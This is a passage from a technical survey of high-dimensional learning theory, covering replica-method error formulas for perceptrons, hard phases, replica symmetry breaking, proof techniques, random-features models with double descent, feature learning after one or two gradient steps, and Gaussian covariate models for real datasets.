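For the hinge loss, 1 − P′ equals 1 for the examples that end up with a margin of exactly 1, and 0 for all others. The middle equation therefore fixes the number of examples on the margin at (1 − λV)d, which is always less than d. In general the equations must be solved numerically, which is easy with only three unknowns. Aubin and colleagues compared the solutions with students trained by standard software at d = 1,000, averaged over 20 runs. The error bars were barely visible around the predicted curves.

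### Three losses and the best possible error

The Bayes-optimal student predicts with the average over the posterior, for which q equals m, so R = √q. A single draw from the posterior is a perceptron picked at random among all those that fit every training label. Its overlap with the teacher is also m, but it has the same length as the teacher, so R is only m, and for large α its error is higher by a factor of √2. The table combines this factor with the decay rates that Aubin and colleagues derived.

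| Student | Test error for large α | Examples per weight for 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0.4417/α | 44 |
| Logistic or hinge loss, λ → 0 | 0.500/α | 50 |
| Random perceptron that fits all labels | 0.62/α | 62 |
| Squared loss, any fixed λ | 0.2405/√α | 578 |

Ridge regression explains the last row. The best linear prediction of sign(s) from s is √(2/π) s, which leaves 36% of the label's variance unexplained. A linear fit treats this remainder as noise, although the labels contain none. The best ridge penalty equals the variance of this noise relative to the signal, so it should be π/2 − 1, or 0.5708, at every α, which is the value Aubin and colleagues found numerically. With many examples, the excess error is about 0.5708/α and the angle between student and teacher is its square root. Dividing the angle by π gives a test error of about 0.2405/√α. Without a penalty, the peak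 at α = 1 returns, and the test error there reaches 0.5, the same as guessing.

The logistic and hinge losses avoid this because they penalise well-classified examples little or not at all, whereas the squared loss penalises a margin of 3 as much as a margin of −1. As λ → 0, both lead to the max-margin student, the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Its error falls like 1/α because few examples determine it. Removing an example with a margin above 1 leaves the student unchanged, so it would have classified that example correctly without having seen it. Only examples with a margin of exactly 1 could have been mistakes, and fewer than d of the n examples have that margin. The test error is therefore at most about 1/α, which is twice the exact value.

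The logistic loss with the best λ at each α does slightly better than max-margin training and comes within about 0.00001 of the Bayes-optimal error. That λ has to shrink as the data grow, because with a fixed penalty the error no longer falls at the optimal rate. This near-optimality depends on the match between student and teacher. When Aubin and colleagues used a teacher whose labels no single plane can separate, logistic regression did very poorly. For a teacher whose distribution is known, they also constructed a non-convex loss and a matching penalty whose minimiser attains the Bayes-optimal error exactly.

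The uniform bounds from learning theory fall only as α^(−1/2), so they do not capture the fast rate. An earlier replica-style calculation had found weight vectors whose error falls as α^(−1/2), so no bound that holds for all weight vectors can fall faster. Aubin and colleagues also evaluated a bound designed for max-margin students, which is about 4√(q/α). Since q grows like α² for this student, the bound grows like √α and soon exceeds 1. They know of no general criterion for whether a given loss leads to the rate 1/α or α^(−1/2).

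Label noise raises a further difficulty, because training without a penalty may then have no solution at small α. If some weight vector classifies every training example correctly, doubling it lowers the logistic loss further, and the weights grow without limit. Huang and Yang calculated the sample ratio below which this happens:

1/α_min = the minimum over c of E[(c y s + g)₊²],

where y is the noisy label and the subscript + replaces negative values by zero. For purely random labels the minimum is ½, at c = 0, so α_min = 2, which is Gardner's storage capacity. For noiseless labels the expression tends to 0 as c → −∞, so the data remain separable at every α.

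### Weights of plus or minus one: the jump and the hard phase

The curves so far are smooth, but if the weights of both teacher and student can only be +1 or −1, the lowest possible error drops abruptly to zero.

Counting the students that agree with the data explains the drop. Before any data, 2^d students are possible, and each label rules some of them out. The logarithm of the number that remain, divided by d, falls from log 2 as α grows. It reaches zero at α ≈ 1.249, and above that ratio only the teacher is left. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) gives this value, which is slightly above the 1.245 of older calculations. Just below the threshold, the remaining students are still far from the teacher. Solving the replica equations there gives an overlap of about 0.70, which means an error of about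 26% for a randomly chosen remaining student and 19% for the Bayes-optimal prediction. This discontinuous change is a first-order transition, like the freezing of water.

No student can do this with fewer than one example per weight, since a label carries at most one bit and the teacher's weights contain d bits. The perceptron needs more because its labels become partly predictable as learning proceeds. Barbier and colleagues also analysed a teacher that outputs +1 if the absolute value of the weighted sum exceeds 0.6745, and −1 otherwise. The two labels are then equally common, and the transition occurs at exactly α = 1, where the error falls from that of random guessing to zero.

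Checking all 2^d students is impossible for large d, so we need to know what a fast algorithm can achieve. Approximate message passing estimates the mean and variance of each weight and refines these estimates in rounds. Each round takes little more computation than multiplying the data matrix by a vector. In the proportional limit, state evolution, a recursion for a single number, gives the exact overlap between the estimate and the teacher after every round. The recursion converges to a stationary point of the replica free entropy.

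This link explains where the message-passing algorithm fails. For the ±1 perceptron, the free entropy as a function of the overlap has one local maximum at an imperfect overlap and another at perfect recovery. At α = 1.249 the maximum at perfect recovery becomes the higher of the two and determines the Bayes-optimal error. The algorithm starts with no information about the teacher, climbs to the imperfect maximum and stays there. Above α ≈ 1.493 that maximum no longer exists, and the algorithm recovers the teacher. With 10,000 weights, about 12,490 examples determine the teacher, but the algorithm needs about 14,930 to find it.

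The interval between the two thresholds is the hard phase. Barbier and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that does better than message passing there, and conjectured that none exists. An older analysis had found competing states up to at least α = 1.628 and raised the possibility that algorithms based on random sampling would fail up to that point. For the teacher with the 0.6745 rule, the hard phase runs from α = 1 to 1.566. A standard network with two hidden layers learned this rule only approximately, even with a considerably larger training set.

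The perceptron with Gaussian weights has no such gap, even if a fraction of the teacher's weights is zero. The optimal error falls smoothly with α, and message passing attains it at every α. However, continuous weights alone do not guarantee that a problem is easy.

### When replica symmetry breaks

At large β the copies have nearly the lowest possible training loss, so under replica symmetry all the near-minimisers lie in a single cluster, which shrinks as β grows. When replica symmetry breaks, the training loss has many valleys of almost equal depth, far apart, and the overlap depends on which two copies one compares. Two copies in the same valley have a higher overlap than two in different valleys. The simplest replacement for the symmetric ansatz allows two values of the overlap. Giorgio Parisi's full version allows a continuous range, which describes valleys inside larger valleys.

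To detect the breakdown, physicists make the overlaps between copies slightly unequal and check whether the symmetric saddle point is stable against the change. De Almeida and Thouless introduced this test for spin glasses in 1978. In the present model with a ridge penalty, the symmetric solution is stable if

α E[(1 − P′(ω))²] < 1.

This is the replicon condition. For the squared loss, the left-hand side is αV²/(1 + V)², the feedback factor g from ridge regression. The interpretation is the same for other losses. A small disturbance of one margin changes the weights, which disturbs the other margins, which changes the weights again, and the condition requires these successive changes to die out.

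A convex loss always passes the test if λ > 0. Where the loss has second derivative ℓ″, the proximal operator has slope P′ = 1/(1 + Vℓ″). For a convex loss this slope lies between 0 and 1, so (1 − P′)² is at most 1 − P′. By the second saddle-point equation, α times the average of 1 − P′ equals 1 − λV, which is less than 1, so α times the average of (1 − P′)² is also less than 1.

Where a loss curves downwards, P′ exceeds 1, so a small change in ω produces a larger change in the trained margin. The extreme case is the loss that counts mistakes, which is 1 for a negative margin and 0 otherwise. Training moves an example with a slightly negative ω to margin 0, which raises the loss on the other examples a little. It leaves an example with ω below −√(2V) where it is, because correcting it would raise their loss by more than the 1 it saves. P therefore jumps at −√(2V), where its slope is infinite,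 and the symmetric solution is unstable whenever some mistakes are unavoidable. This instability does not arise for continuous weights if the student can fit every label. Each example then restricts the weights to one side of a plane, and the weights that satisfy every restriction form a single connected region. This is why Gardner could find the correct capacity of 2 with replica symmetry.

Ignoring replica symmetry breaking makes the predicted fit too good. This explains why the symmetric calculation of the perceptron's Rademacher complexity gives a decay of α^(−1/3) instead of α^(−1/2). The complexity measures how well the perceptron can fit random labels, and the best fit is the one with the fewest mistakes, a minimisation problem in which replica symmetry breaks. At α = 1,000, the two powers differ by a factor of about 3.

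With ±1 weights, another warning sign is a negative logarithm of the number of perfect students, which would mean fewer than one student. For random labels, the logarithm reaches zero at α ≈ 0.83, which Gabrié and colleagues give as the storage capacity, and the symmetric formula would make it negative beyond that point. Even below capacity, typical solutions have no others nearby. The rarer solutions in dense regions, which efficient algorithms tend to find, also generalise better, according to the calculations that Gabrié and colleagues review.

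Replica symmetry holds for the Bayes-optimal student, whose prior and noise model are correct. The teacher is then statistically equivalent to a draw from the posterior, so the overlap between two posterior samples has the same distribution as the overlap between a sample and the teacher, and it concentrates on a single value. The posterior of the ±1 perceptron is therefore replica symmetric even in the hard phase, which shows that a problem can be computationally hard when the simplest replica formula is exact.

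For a practitioner, the more visible consequence of many valleys is that the result of training depends on the starting weights. Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, demonstrated this for linear regression with the Tukey loss, which resembles the squared loss for small errors and is flat for large ones, so outliers contribute nothing to the gradient. On each of 30 data sets with d = 200, they ran gradient descent from 30 random starting points. All the runs on a data set ended at the same weights when α was above a threshold that depends on the noise, and at very different weights when it was below.

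A non-convex training loss can still be useful. Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions*, compared losses on data in which a fraction of the labels were outliers. With tuned parameters, the Tukey loss gave a lower error than both the squared loss and the Huber loss, a convex loss that grows only linearly for large errors. In another example they made λ slightly negative, so that the penalty falls as the weights grow and the training loss has no lowest value. A local minimum with small weights still exists if λ is above a critical value. At d = 1,000, gradient descent reached this minimum from small initial weights but diverged from larger ones.

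### Proofs for convex losses and for the best possible error

For convex losses, the main tool is an inequality that Yehoram Gordon proved in 1985. A convex loss can be written as a maximum over linear functions, which turns training into a problem of the form

minimum over w, maximum over u, of uᵀXw/√d + terms without X,

where X is the n × d matrix of inputs. Gordon's inequality compares this problem with a simpler one in which ‖w‖ gᵀu + ‖u‖ hᵀw replaces uᵀXw. Here g and h are random Gaussian vectors of n and d entries, so nd random numbers give way to n + d. In the simpler problem, w matters only through its length, its overlap with the teacher and its product with h, and the optimisation reduces to a few scalars.

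The solution of the simpler problem is a lower bound on the training loss. If the original problem is convex in w and concave in u, we can swap the minimum and the maximum, and the same comparison then gives a matching upper bound. Aubin and colleagues used this argument to prove the formulas for any convex loss with a ridge penalty, then showed that the resulting equations are equivalent to the replica equations. For a non-convex loss, the argument gives only the lower bound, which can be below the true training loss, just as the replica-symmetric prediction is when replica symmetry breaks.

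Another approach is to design a message-passing algorithm whose fixed points are stationary points of the training loss, and to track it exactly with state evolution. The difficult part is showing that the algorithm converges to the minimiser. State evolution is exact for any fixed number of iterations as d → ∞, but a result about the minimiser also requires the number of iterations to go to infinity.

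Neither method covers the Bayes-optimal error, which involves an average over the posterior instead of a minimum. Barbier and colleagues proved the replica formula for this error by interpolating between two problems with a parameter t. At t = 0 the problem is the original one. At t = 1 each weight is estimated from its own noisy measurement, and the free entropy is easy to compute. As t goes from 0 to 1, the change in free entropy is the replica expression plus a remainder that depends on how much the overlap fluctuates. Because the student's prior and noise model are correct, the overlap concentrates and the remainder vanishes. The proof confirmed the jump of the ±1 perceptron, which physicists had predicted in about 1990. The input entries must be independent but need not be Gaussian.

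### Proofs without convexity

Vilucchio and colleagues combined the first two methods to prove the replica-symmetric formula for non-convex losses. Gordon's inequality gives a lower bound on the training loss. To show that some weight vector attains it, they run message passing from a mixture of the teacher's weights and random noise, chosen to have the predicted overlaps. No practical algorithm could start there, but the proof only has to show that such weights exist. If the replicon condition holds, the changes to the weights shrink exponentially from round to round, and the training loss converges to the lower bound.

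The theorem requires two main conditions at the predicted solution: the replicon condition must hold and the proximal operator must be continuous. It also requires a penalty or constraint that keeps the weights bounded. Physicists had used the replicon condition all along, so the proof covers the range in which they expected the symmetric formula to be right. But the theorem describes the global minimiser, and gradient descent might stop at another minimum.

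Excluding other minima requires counting them. *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension* (Asgari, Montanari and Saeed, 2025) does this with the Kac-Rice formula, which gives the expected number of points where a random function has zero slope. At each w, the formula multiplies the probability density of a zero gradient by the average absolute value of the determinant of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Integrating over all w with given overlaps, and keeping only points where the loss curves upwards in every direction, gives a bound of the form exp(−nΦ) on the expected number of local minima with those overlaps. The formula is simplest for Gaussian functions, but the gradient of a training loss is not Gaussian even if the inputs are. The paper therefore applies the formula to a larger set of variables that is Gaussian and includes the student's outputs on the training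 examples.

If Φ is positive, local minima with those overlaps are exponentially unlikely, because the probability that at least one exists is at most the expected number. If Φ is zero at a single set of overlaps and positive everywhere else, every local minimum that the theorem covers must have the same training and test error. Asgari and colleagues showed that this happens for strictly convex losses. Their result reproduces the known formulas and proves some that had been conjectures, including some for classification into more than two classes. A negative Φ is inconclusive, because rare data sets with enormous numbers of minima can inflate the expected number, just as rare outcomes inflated the mean of 2^X in the coin example.

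In February 2026 Montanari and Saeed extended the argument to non-convex losses. If the test loss has a single minimiser, all well-behaved local minima of the training loss typically share the same overlaps once α exceeds a constant. Earlier general results required n to be at least of order d log d, which lies outside the proportional limit. Montanari and Saeed's equations generalise those for convex losses, and the replicon condition now ensures that the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues in the limit. For the Tukey loss, the formulas matched simulations at smaller α than the proof covers. They conjecture an exact threshold at which gradient descent would begin to find the same minimum from every starting point.

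Most of these proofs assume Gaussian inputs. In November 2026, Zhang, Louart and colleagues proved error formulas for convex losses with a class of non-Gaussian inputs in *An Asymptotic One-Sample Surrogate for Non-Gaussian ERM with General Convex Regularization*. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) gives a heuristic account of when Gaussian formulas fail for such inputs.

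| Single-layer problem | Result | Method | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible error (Barbier and colleagues) | Free entropy, overlap and error | Interpolation | Correct prior and noise model, independent inputs |
| Convex loss, ridge penalty (Aubin and colleagues) | Overlaps and test error | Gordon's inequality | Gaussian inputs |
| Convex loss, other inputs (Zhang and colleagues) | Prediction and classification errors | Comparison with a one-sample problem | Restrictions on the input distribution and penalty |
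| Non-convex loss, global minimum (Vilucchio and colleagues) | Lowest loss and overlaps | Gordon's inequality and message passing | Replicon condition, continuous proximal operator, Gaussian inputs |
| Non-convex loss, local minima (Montanari and Saeed) | One set of overlaps for all | Kac-Rice formula | Large enough α, smooth loss, Gaussian inputs |

None of these theorems gives the exact minimum once replica symmetry breaks. Vilucchio and colleagues leave that case to future work and expect it to need a comparison inequality that can handle many separate valleys.

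## Random features: a hidden layer that is fixed or moved by one gradient step

Ridge regression and the perceptron have no hidden layer. The random-features model adds one in the simplest possible way: it draws the hidden weights at random and never changes them. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed it in 2007 as a fast approximation to kernel methods, which predict from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. The network is

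f(x) = (1/√p) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x/√d), with j running from 1 to p,

where every wⱼ consists of d independent Gaussian numbers of variance 1. Training chooses only the output weights aⱼ, by minimising the loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖a‖². Since the output is linear in these weights, a convex loss stays convex and replica symmetry holds.

In ridge regression, d is both the number of inputs and the number of trained weights. In the random features model, p can vary while the task stays the same, so we can study what happens when only the network grows. The model also approximates very wide networks in the "lazy" regime, where training barely moves the hidden weights. In this section, n, d and p go to infinity together at fixed ratios.

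### Gaussian equivalence

The difficulty is the nonlinearity σ, because the features σ(wⱼ·x/√d) are not Gaussian even if x is. The remedy is to split the activation into three parts. For a standard Gaussian z,

σ(z) = κ₀ + κ₁z + remainder,

with κ₀ = E[σ(z)] and κ₁ = E[zσ(z)]. The remainder is uncorrelated with z and has variance κ⋆² = E[σ(z)²] − κ₀² − κ₁². Gaussian equivalence replaces the remainder by independent Gaussian noise of the same variance, so that feature j becomes

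κ₀ + κ₁ wⱼ·x/√d + κ⋆ × noise.

For the sign function, κ₀ = 0, κ₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and κ⋆ = √(1 − 2/π) ≈ 0.60. For the rectified linear unit, which outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, κ₀ ≈ 0.40, κ₁ ≈ 0.50 and κ⋆ ≈ 0.30.

The replacement works, even though the remainder is a deterministic function of z, because different hidden units have nearly uncorrelated remainders. The weighted sums of two units have a correlation ρ = wᵢ·wⱼ/d of order 1/√d, which is about 0.01 for d = 10,000. We can expand the activation in the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, which are uncorrelated under the Gaussian distribution. The covariance between the degree-ℓ parts of two units is then proportional to ρ^ℓ. The linear parts have correlations of order 1/√d, which add up to a finite effect across about d units. The remainders have correlations of order 1/d or less, and their combined effect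 is negligible in the limit.

### Why a frozen layer learns only linear functions

The same counting determines what the network can learn. Suppose the teacher's label is y = g(s), where s = w*·x/√d, and g splits in the same way into a constant, a linear part g₁s and a remainder. The weighted sum of one hidden unit has a correlation of order 1/√d with s, so the feature's covariance is of order 1/√d with the linear part of the target and of order 1/d with the quadratic part.

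Each feature carries its own noise of variance κ⋆², so p features can together capture a target variance of at most the order of p times the squared covariance. If p grows like d, this bound stays finite for the linear part, where it is p/d, and vanishes for the quadratic part, where it is p/d². The features then cannot capture the quadratic part even with unlimited data. Unlimited features would not help either when n grows like d, since a general quadratic function of d inputs has about d²/2 coefficients.

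The nonlinear part of the target therefore acts as label noise. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) combines earlier results to show that, whatever the penalty, the expected squared error is at least the variance of the nonlinear part. This bound also covers kernels that depend only on distances or inner products between inputs, and the neural tangent kernel, which describes lazy training. For the target sin(s), the variance is 0.432 and the linear part accounts for 0.368 of it, so none of these methods gets an error below 0.064. For the target s³ − 3s, which has no linear part, none of them does better than predicting zero.

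### The replica formula for random features

Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model*, used Gaussian equivalence inside a replica calculation that covers any convex loss and a wide range of feature matrices. After the replacement, the network with κ₀ = 0 is a noisy linear model. Its effective weights on the original inputs are u = (1/√p) Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ, and its output is κ₁ u·x/√d plus noise of variance κ⋆²‖a‖²/p. Three overlaps therefore suffice: u·w*/d, ‖u‖²/d and ‖a‖²/p. They enter the test error through two combinations,

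M = κ₁ u·w*/d and Q = κ₁²‖u‖²/d + κ⋆²‖a‖²/p.

M is the covariance between the output and s, and Q is the variance of the output. For a noiseless linear teacher, the expected squared error is 1 − 2M + Q, as in ridge regression. For a teacher that outputs sign(s), the fraction of wrong labels is arccos(M/√Q)/π, as for the perceptron. The saddle-point equations depend on the loss through the same proximal operator as before, and on the random hidden weights only through the eigenvalues of the matrix (1/d) Σⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ.

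Gerace and colleagues conjectured that the formula is exact for convex losses. Song Mei and Andrea Montanari had already used random matrix theory to prove an equivalent formula for the squared loss with Gaussian hidden weights. Hong Hu and Yue Lu have since proved Gaussian equivalence for a broad class of convex losses. The replica derivation also assumes that certain sums over the trained weights stay as small as sums of random terms would. Gerace and colleagues checked this assumption by simulation. With the logistic loss, sign features, d = 200 and n = 600, networks trained on the true features and on their Gaussian replacements both matched the predicted curves.

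### Double descent as the network grows

For the squared loss with a vanishing penalty, the equations can be solved almost by hand. The table uses sign features, labels from a sign teacher and n = 3d examples.

| Features per example, p/n | M | Q | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 34% |
| 1 | 0.63 | diverges | 50% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 28% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 18% |
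| no limit | 0.63 | 0.51 | 15% |

The table shows double descent in model size. The peak is at the interpolation threshold, p = n, and has the same cause as in ridge regression. M and Q explain the two descents. Up to p = n, additional features preserve more of the input, and M grows. Beyond p = n, M stops changing because the number of examples limits it. The second descent comes entirely from the falling variance of the output.

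The limit of infinitely many features has a simple interpretation. Random-features regression then becomes ordinary ridge regression on the original inputs, with the penalty

(λ + κ⋆²)/κ₁².

The nonlinearity acts as a ridge penalty even when λ = 0. For sign features, this penalty is π/2 − 1, which is also the best ridge penalty for a perceptron teacher. An infinitely wide unpenalised network therefore does exactly as well as the best-tuned ridge regression, so on this task the second descent only brings the error back down to what a linear model can achieve. Every finite network in the table does worse than least squares without a hidden layer, which has an error of 15.6%.

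With the logistic loss, the error peaks at a smaller p than with the squared loss, because the logistic loss can reach zero as soon as some choice of output weights classifies every training example correctly, which takes fewer weights than fitting n numbers exactly. When n is much smaller than d, the features resemble unstructured noise and the peak is at p = n/2, which matches Gardner's capacity of two patterns per weight. With more examples per input dimension, the features become correlated with each other and with the labels, and fewer than n/2 weights are enough. Gerace and colleagues found that the logistic loss gave a lower error than the squared loss except in a small region around its own peak. Tuning λ lowered the error for both.

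### Orthogonal hidden weights

Orthogonal hidden weight vectors work better than Gaussian ones. With Gaussian weights, some input directions happen to lie along many of the wⱼ and others along few, so the features capture some directions poorly. With orthogonal weights, the eigenvalues in the formula are equal when p is at least d. Even with unlimited data, the best linear combination of sign features at p = d misses 52% of the variance of s with Gaussian weights and 36% with orthogonal weights.

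In the tests of Gerace and colleagues, orthogonal features always had the lower error and needed fewer features to approach the infinite-width limit. Because the formula depends only on the eigenvalues, it also applies to deterministic matrices such as the Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +1 or −1 and which a computer can apply quickly. Simulations with Hadamard and cosine-transform matrices at d = 256 agreed with the formula.

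### Training on gradients as well

In physics and engineering, the data often include the gradient of the target, which describes how the label changes with each input. Sobolev training adds this information to the training loss. Fisher and colleagues used their replica calculation for random features to test whether this always helps. Their training loss includes the mismatch between the network's gradient and the teacher's, projected onto a few random directions.

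Each projection acts much like an additional set of n examples. With one projection, the interpolation peak moves from p = n to p = 2n, and every further projection moves it by another n. Sobolev training with one projection therefore avoids the peak of ordinary training at p = n, but has a peak at p = 2n that ordinary training avoids. Sobolev training helps mainly when the network has few features relative to the data. For networks with many more features than examples, Fisher and colleagues found no case in which the gradient data improved the prediction of function values, even when the data had no noise.

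The predicted gradients sometimes got worse too. When the target is an odd function of s, such as arctan(s), its slope is even in s and so has no linear part. A network that can learn only linear functions can then fit only the constant part of the projected gradient, and the rest acts as noise. Large networks did benefit from gradient data in earlier experiments, but the inputs there had only two dimensions. Fully trained networks may also behave differently because they can adapt their features.

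### When the second descent does not help

The random features model has most recently been used to study diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. A diffusion model is trained by regression to predict the noise in a noisy image. Regression models can fit their training data exactly and still generalise well, but large diffusion models start to reproduce their training images when trained for long enough. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) uses random features to explain this difference.

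Suppose the training set contains b noisy copies of each of n images. The network has d outputs and hence pd trained weights, which must satisfy nbd conditions, so the test error peaks at p = nb. But the error already starts to rise near p = n for any b. After the peak, it falls below its first minimum when b = 1 but settles above that minimum when b is larger, a change visible from b = 2. This happens because many copies of the same images pull the network towards the ideal denoiser for the training set, which restores those images, instead of the ideal denoiser for the whole distribution. The variance still falls after the peak, as in ordinary regression, but the bias grows.

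In practice b is in the thousands, so real models are on the rising part of the curve, far before the peak. With the best penalty for each size, though, the test error of the random-features model falls steadily as p grows. Urfin and colleagues saw similar behaviour in convolutional networks with 29,000 to 240 million parameters, trained on small grey-scale photographs of faces, with early stopping in place of the penalty. Large networks stopped at the right time did better than smaller ones trained to the end.

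### The first gradient step

All these results assume fixed hidden weights. The smallest change is to train them for one gradient step and then freeze them. The usual protocol takes this step on n₀ = α₀d examples, with the output weights held at their initial values. It then fits the output weights by ridge regression on n fresh examples, so that the features are independent of the regression data.

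At the start the network's output is close to zero, so its error on example i is about yᵢ. The step then adds to wⱼ a multiple of

aⱼ Σᵢ yᵢ σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ/√d) xᵢ.

The slope σ′ varies from example to example around its mean κ₁. Replacing σ′ with κ₁ turns the expression into κ₁aⱼ Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so all hidden units move along the same direction v, in proportion to their output weights. Ba and colleagues proved that the change in the weight matrix is approximately a rank-one matrix, or spike.

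The direction v is a simple linear estimate of the teacher. The average of yx is g₁w*/√d, and the finite number of examples adds random scatter. The cosine of the angle between v and w* comes out as

g₁/√(g₁² + h/α₀), with h = E[g(s)²].

For the target sin(s) it is 0.68 at α₀ = 1, 0.82 at α₀ = 2.5 and 0.95 at α₀ = 10.

Ba and colleagues proved that a small gradient step improves on the frozen layer, but that Gaussian equivalence still holds afterwards, so the network cannot beat the best linear model. To beat it, the step must change each unit's weighted sum by an amount comparable to the sum itself. Because the output averages over p units, the gradient for each unit is of order 1/p. If the hidden weight vectors start with length 1, the step size η must therefore grow in proportion to p, or equivalently to d. Ba and colleagues proved that steps this large bring the error below the linear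 lower bound for certain targets.

### What becomes learnable along the new direction

Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, turned this picture into a formula for the test error. Their spiked random-features model gives every hidden unit the weights wⱼ + rv, where wⱼ is random and v has length √d. If all output weights start equal, the strength of the spike is

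r = (η/p) κ₁ √(g₁² + h/α₀).

On an input x, the weighted sum of unit j is then zⱼ + rt, where zⱼ is the unit's own random part and t = v·x/√d is the same for all units. For a given t, the earlier split applies to the shifted activation σ(z + rt). Its coefficients now depend on t:

μ₀(t) = E[σ(z + rt)] and μ₁(t) = E[zσ(z + rt)].

The constant part has become a nonlinear function of the input. All p units share it, so the output weights can add it up, whereas the nonlinear parts in a frozen layer differ from unit to unit and remain noise. Along v, the network can represent combinations of μ₀(t) and tμ₁(t), but in directions perpendicular to v it can still represent only linear functions. Cui and colleagues call this conditional Gaussian equivalence, and their replica calculation keeps t fixed until the final average.

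When the activation is the S-shaped error function, erf, μ₀ has an explicit form. For a large first batch, v coincides with w* and μ₀(t) = erf(rt/√3). A step with r = √3 makes the target erf(s) exactly learnable. For the target sin(s), the same step gives a squared error of at most 0.008, about an eighth of the 0.064 that no linear method can beat. This bound comes from fitting the target with the best multiple of μ₀ alone. Because r depends on the step size η and sets how sharply μ₀ bends, η partly determines which functions the network can learn.

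Behrad Moniri and others showed in 2023 that, for intermediate step sizes, the learnable functions of t are polynomials whose degree rises in jumps as the step size grows. A term t^ℓ enters each unit's feature with a strength of order r^ℓ, and p units together raise it by a factor of √p. The term therefore stands out if r shrinks more slowly than p^(−1/(2ℓ)), which is p^(−1/4) for a quadratic term and p^(−1/6) for a cubic one.

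### Simulations and proof

Cui and colleagues tested the formula on two-layer networks after a gradient step, rather than on the spiked model it describes. With d = 2,000, tanh activations and η = d, the predictions closely matched the networks' errors for the targets tanh(s) and sin(s). On the sine target, the error stayed well above the linear bound when the first layer was frozen, but fell below it when the first layer was trained. Larger first batches gave lower errors because they align v better with the teacher. In simulations of the spiked model itself, even a weak spike of r = 0.2 lowered the error considerably.

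Besides using the replica method, Cui and colleagues make one simplification. They treat any change the gradient step makes to the hidden weights that the spike does not capture as unstructured noise. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*, determined when this is justified. If the first batch grows faster than d, by at least a small power of d, the simplification is correct, and they proved the formula for the test error without replicas. If the first batch is proportional to d, as in the simulations above, the remaining change has a preferred orientation that the spiked model leaves out, so the formula is an approximation, though evidently a good one.

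### What one step cannot learn

A single step finds only one direction, v. If the labels are a sum of functions of several projections of the input, v is a weighted sum of the corresponding teacher vectors, with weights set by the linear part of each function. The network can then learn a nonlinear function of the input's projection onto v, but it cannot separate the individual teacher vectors.

A direction whose function has no linear part does not appear in the blend. For the target s³ − 3s, the average of yx is zero, so v is only scatter and the large step adds a random direction. To find the teacher in one step, the first batch would have to grow like d³ instead of d, because the target's information exponent, the degree of its lowest Hermite polynomial, is 3.

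Even along the right direction, the network usually learns only an approximation of the target. If all output weights start equal, it can combine only two functions, μ₀(t) and tμ₁(t). Different starting values give it more functions, because units with different output weights move by different amounts and so bend at different places. Ten distinct values, for example, generally give it twenty functions.

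### A second step

Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, analysed a second gradient step on the hidden weights, still with n, d and p in proportion. After the first step, the slope σ′ in the gradient depends on tᵢ, the projection of example i on the direction just learned. Expanding the slope in powers of tᵢ produces a series of new directions,

Σᵢ yᵢ tᵢ^ℓ xᵢ, with ℓ = 0, 1, 2, …

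The number of directions that stand out from the random part of the weights depends on both step sizes. If the step sizes grow like p^A and p^B, with A and B below ½, the number of new directions beyond ℓ = 0 is B/(½ − A), rounded down, up to a maximum set by the degree of the activation. When A + B is less than ½, there are no new directions, and two steps on the same batch have the same effect as one step of their combined size.

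If the second step uses a fresh batch, the new directions never align with a teacher direction whose function has no linear part. Reusing the first batch makes alignment possible, because the first direction was a sum over the training examples, including example i. The projection tᵢ therefore contains a multiple of the example's own label, roughly (d/n)yᵢ, and the term with ℓ = 2 contains yᵢ³. For the target y = s³ − 3s, the average of sy is 0 but the average of sy³ is 324, so the direction can be detected from the cubed labels. Researchers had already found the same advantage of repeated data in narrow networks.

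Moniri and Hassani confirmed the effect in a network with 14,000 inputs and 20,000 hidden units, using 40,000 examples, A = 0.3 and B = 0.4. After two steps on the same batch, one of the two leading directions in the hidden weights was aligned with the teacher, whereas neither was aligned with it when they used fresh data.

Even then, none of the new directions points towards the teacher if the label is an even function of s, such as s² − 1, because the average of s times any power of the label is zero by symmetry. The theorems describe the hidden weights, not the test error, so there is not yet a two-step version of the error formula that Cui and colleagues derived for one step.

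## Real datasets: where formulas for Gaussian data hold and fail

Nearly all the formulas so far assume Gaussian inputs, usually independent ones. But neighbouring pixels in an image have similar values, and most pixels are black in MNIST, a data set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. Formulas for Gaussian data still closely reproduce some learning curves on MNIST, but fail on others.

A formula can succeed on real data in several senses. The weakest claim is that it reproduces a learning curve after someone has measured the feature covariances on the whole data set. A stronger claim is that it predicts the curve before the data exist. A separate claim is that it still holds when the test data and training data come from different distributions. Most of the image experiments below support only the weakest claim.

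### The Gaussian covariate model

Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, allowed for realistic correlations by giving teacher and student different features of the same input. The teacher computes the label from a weighted sum of its features u. The student's output is w·v/√p, where v is the vector of its p features and w is the vector of its weights. In the model, u and v are jointly Gaussian, with one covariance matrix for the teacher's features, one for the student's, and one for the correlations between the two. If the correlations between u and v are weak, the student cannot express the teacher's rule well, however much data it has.

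They proved formulas for the training and test errors for any convex loss, in the limit where n, p and the number of teacher features grow in proportion. The proof uses Gordon's inequality, and the replica method gives the same equations.

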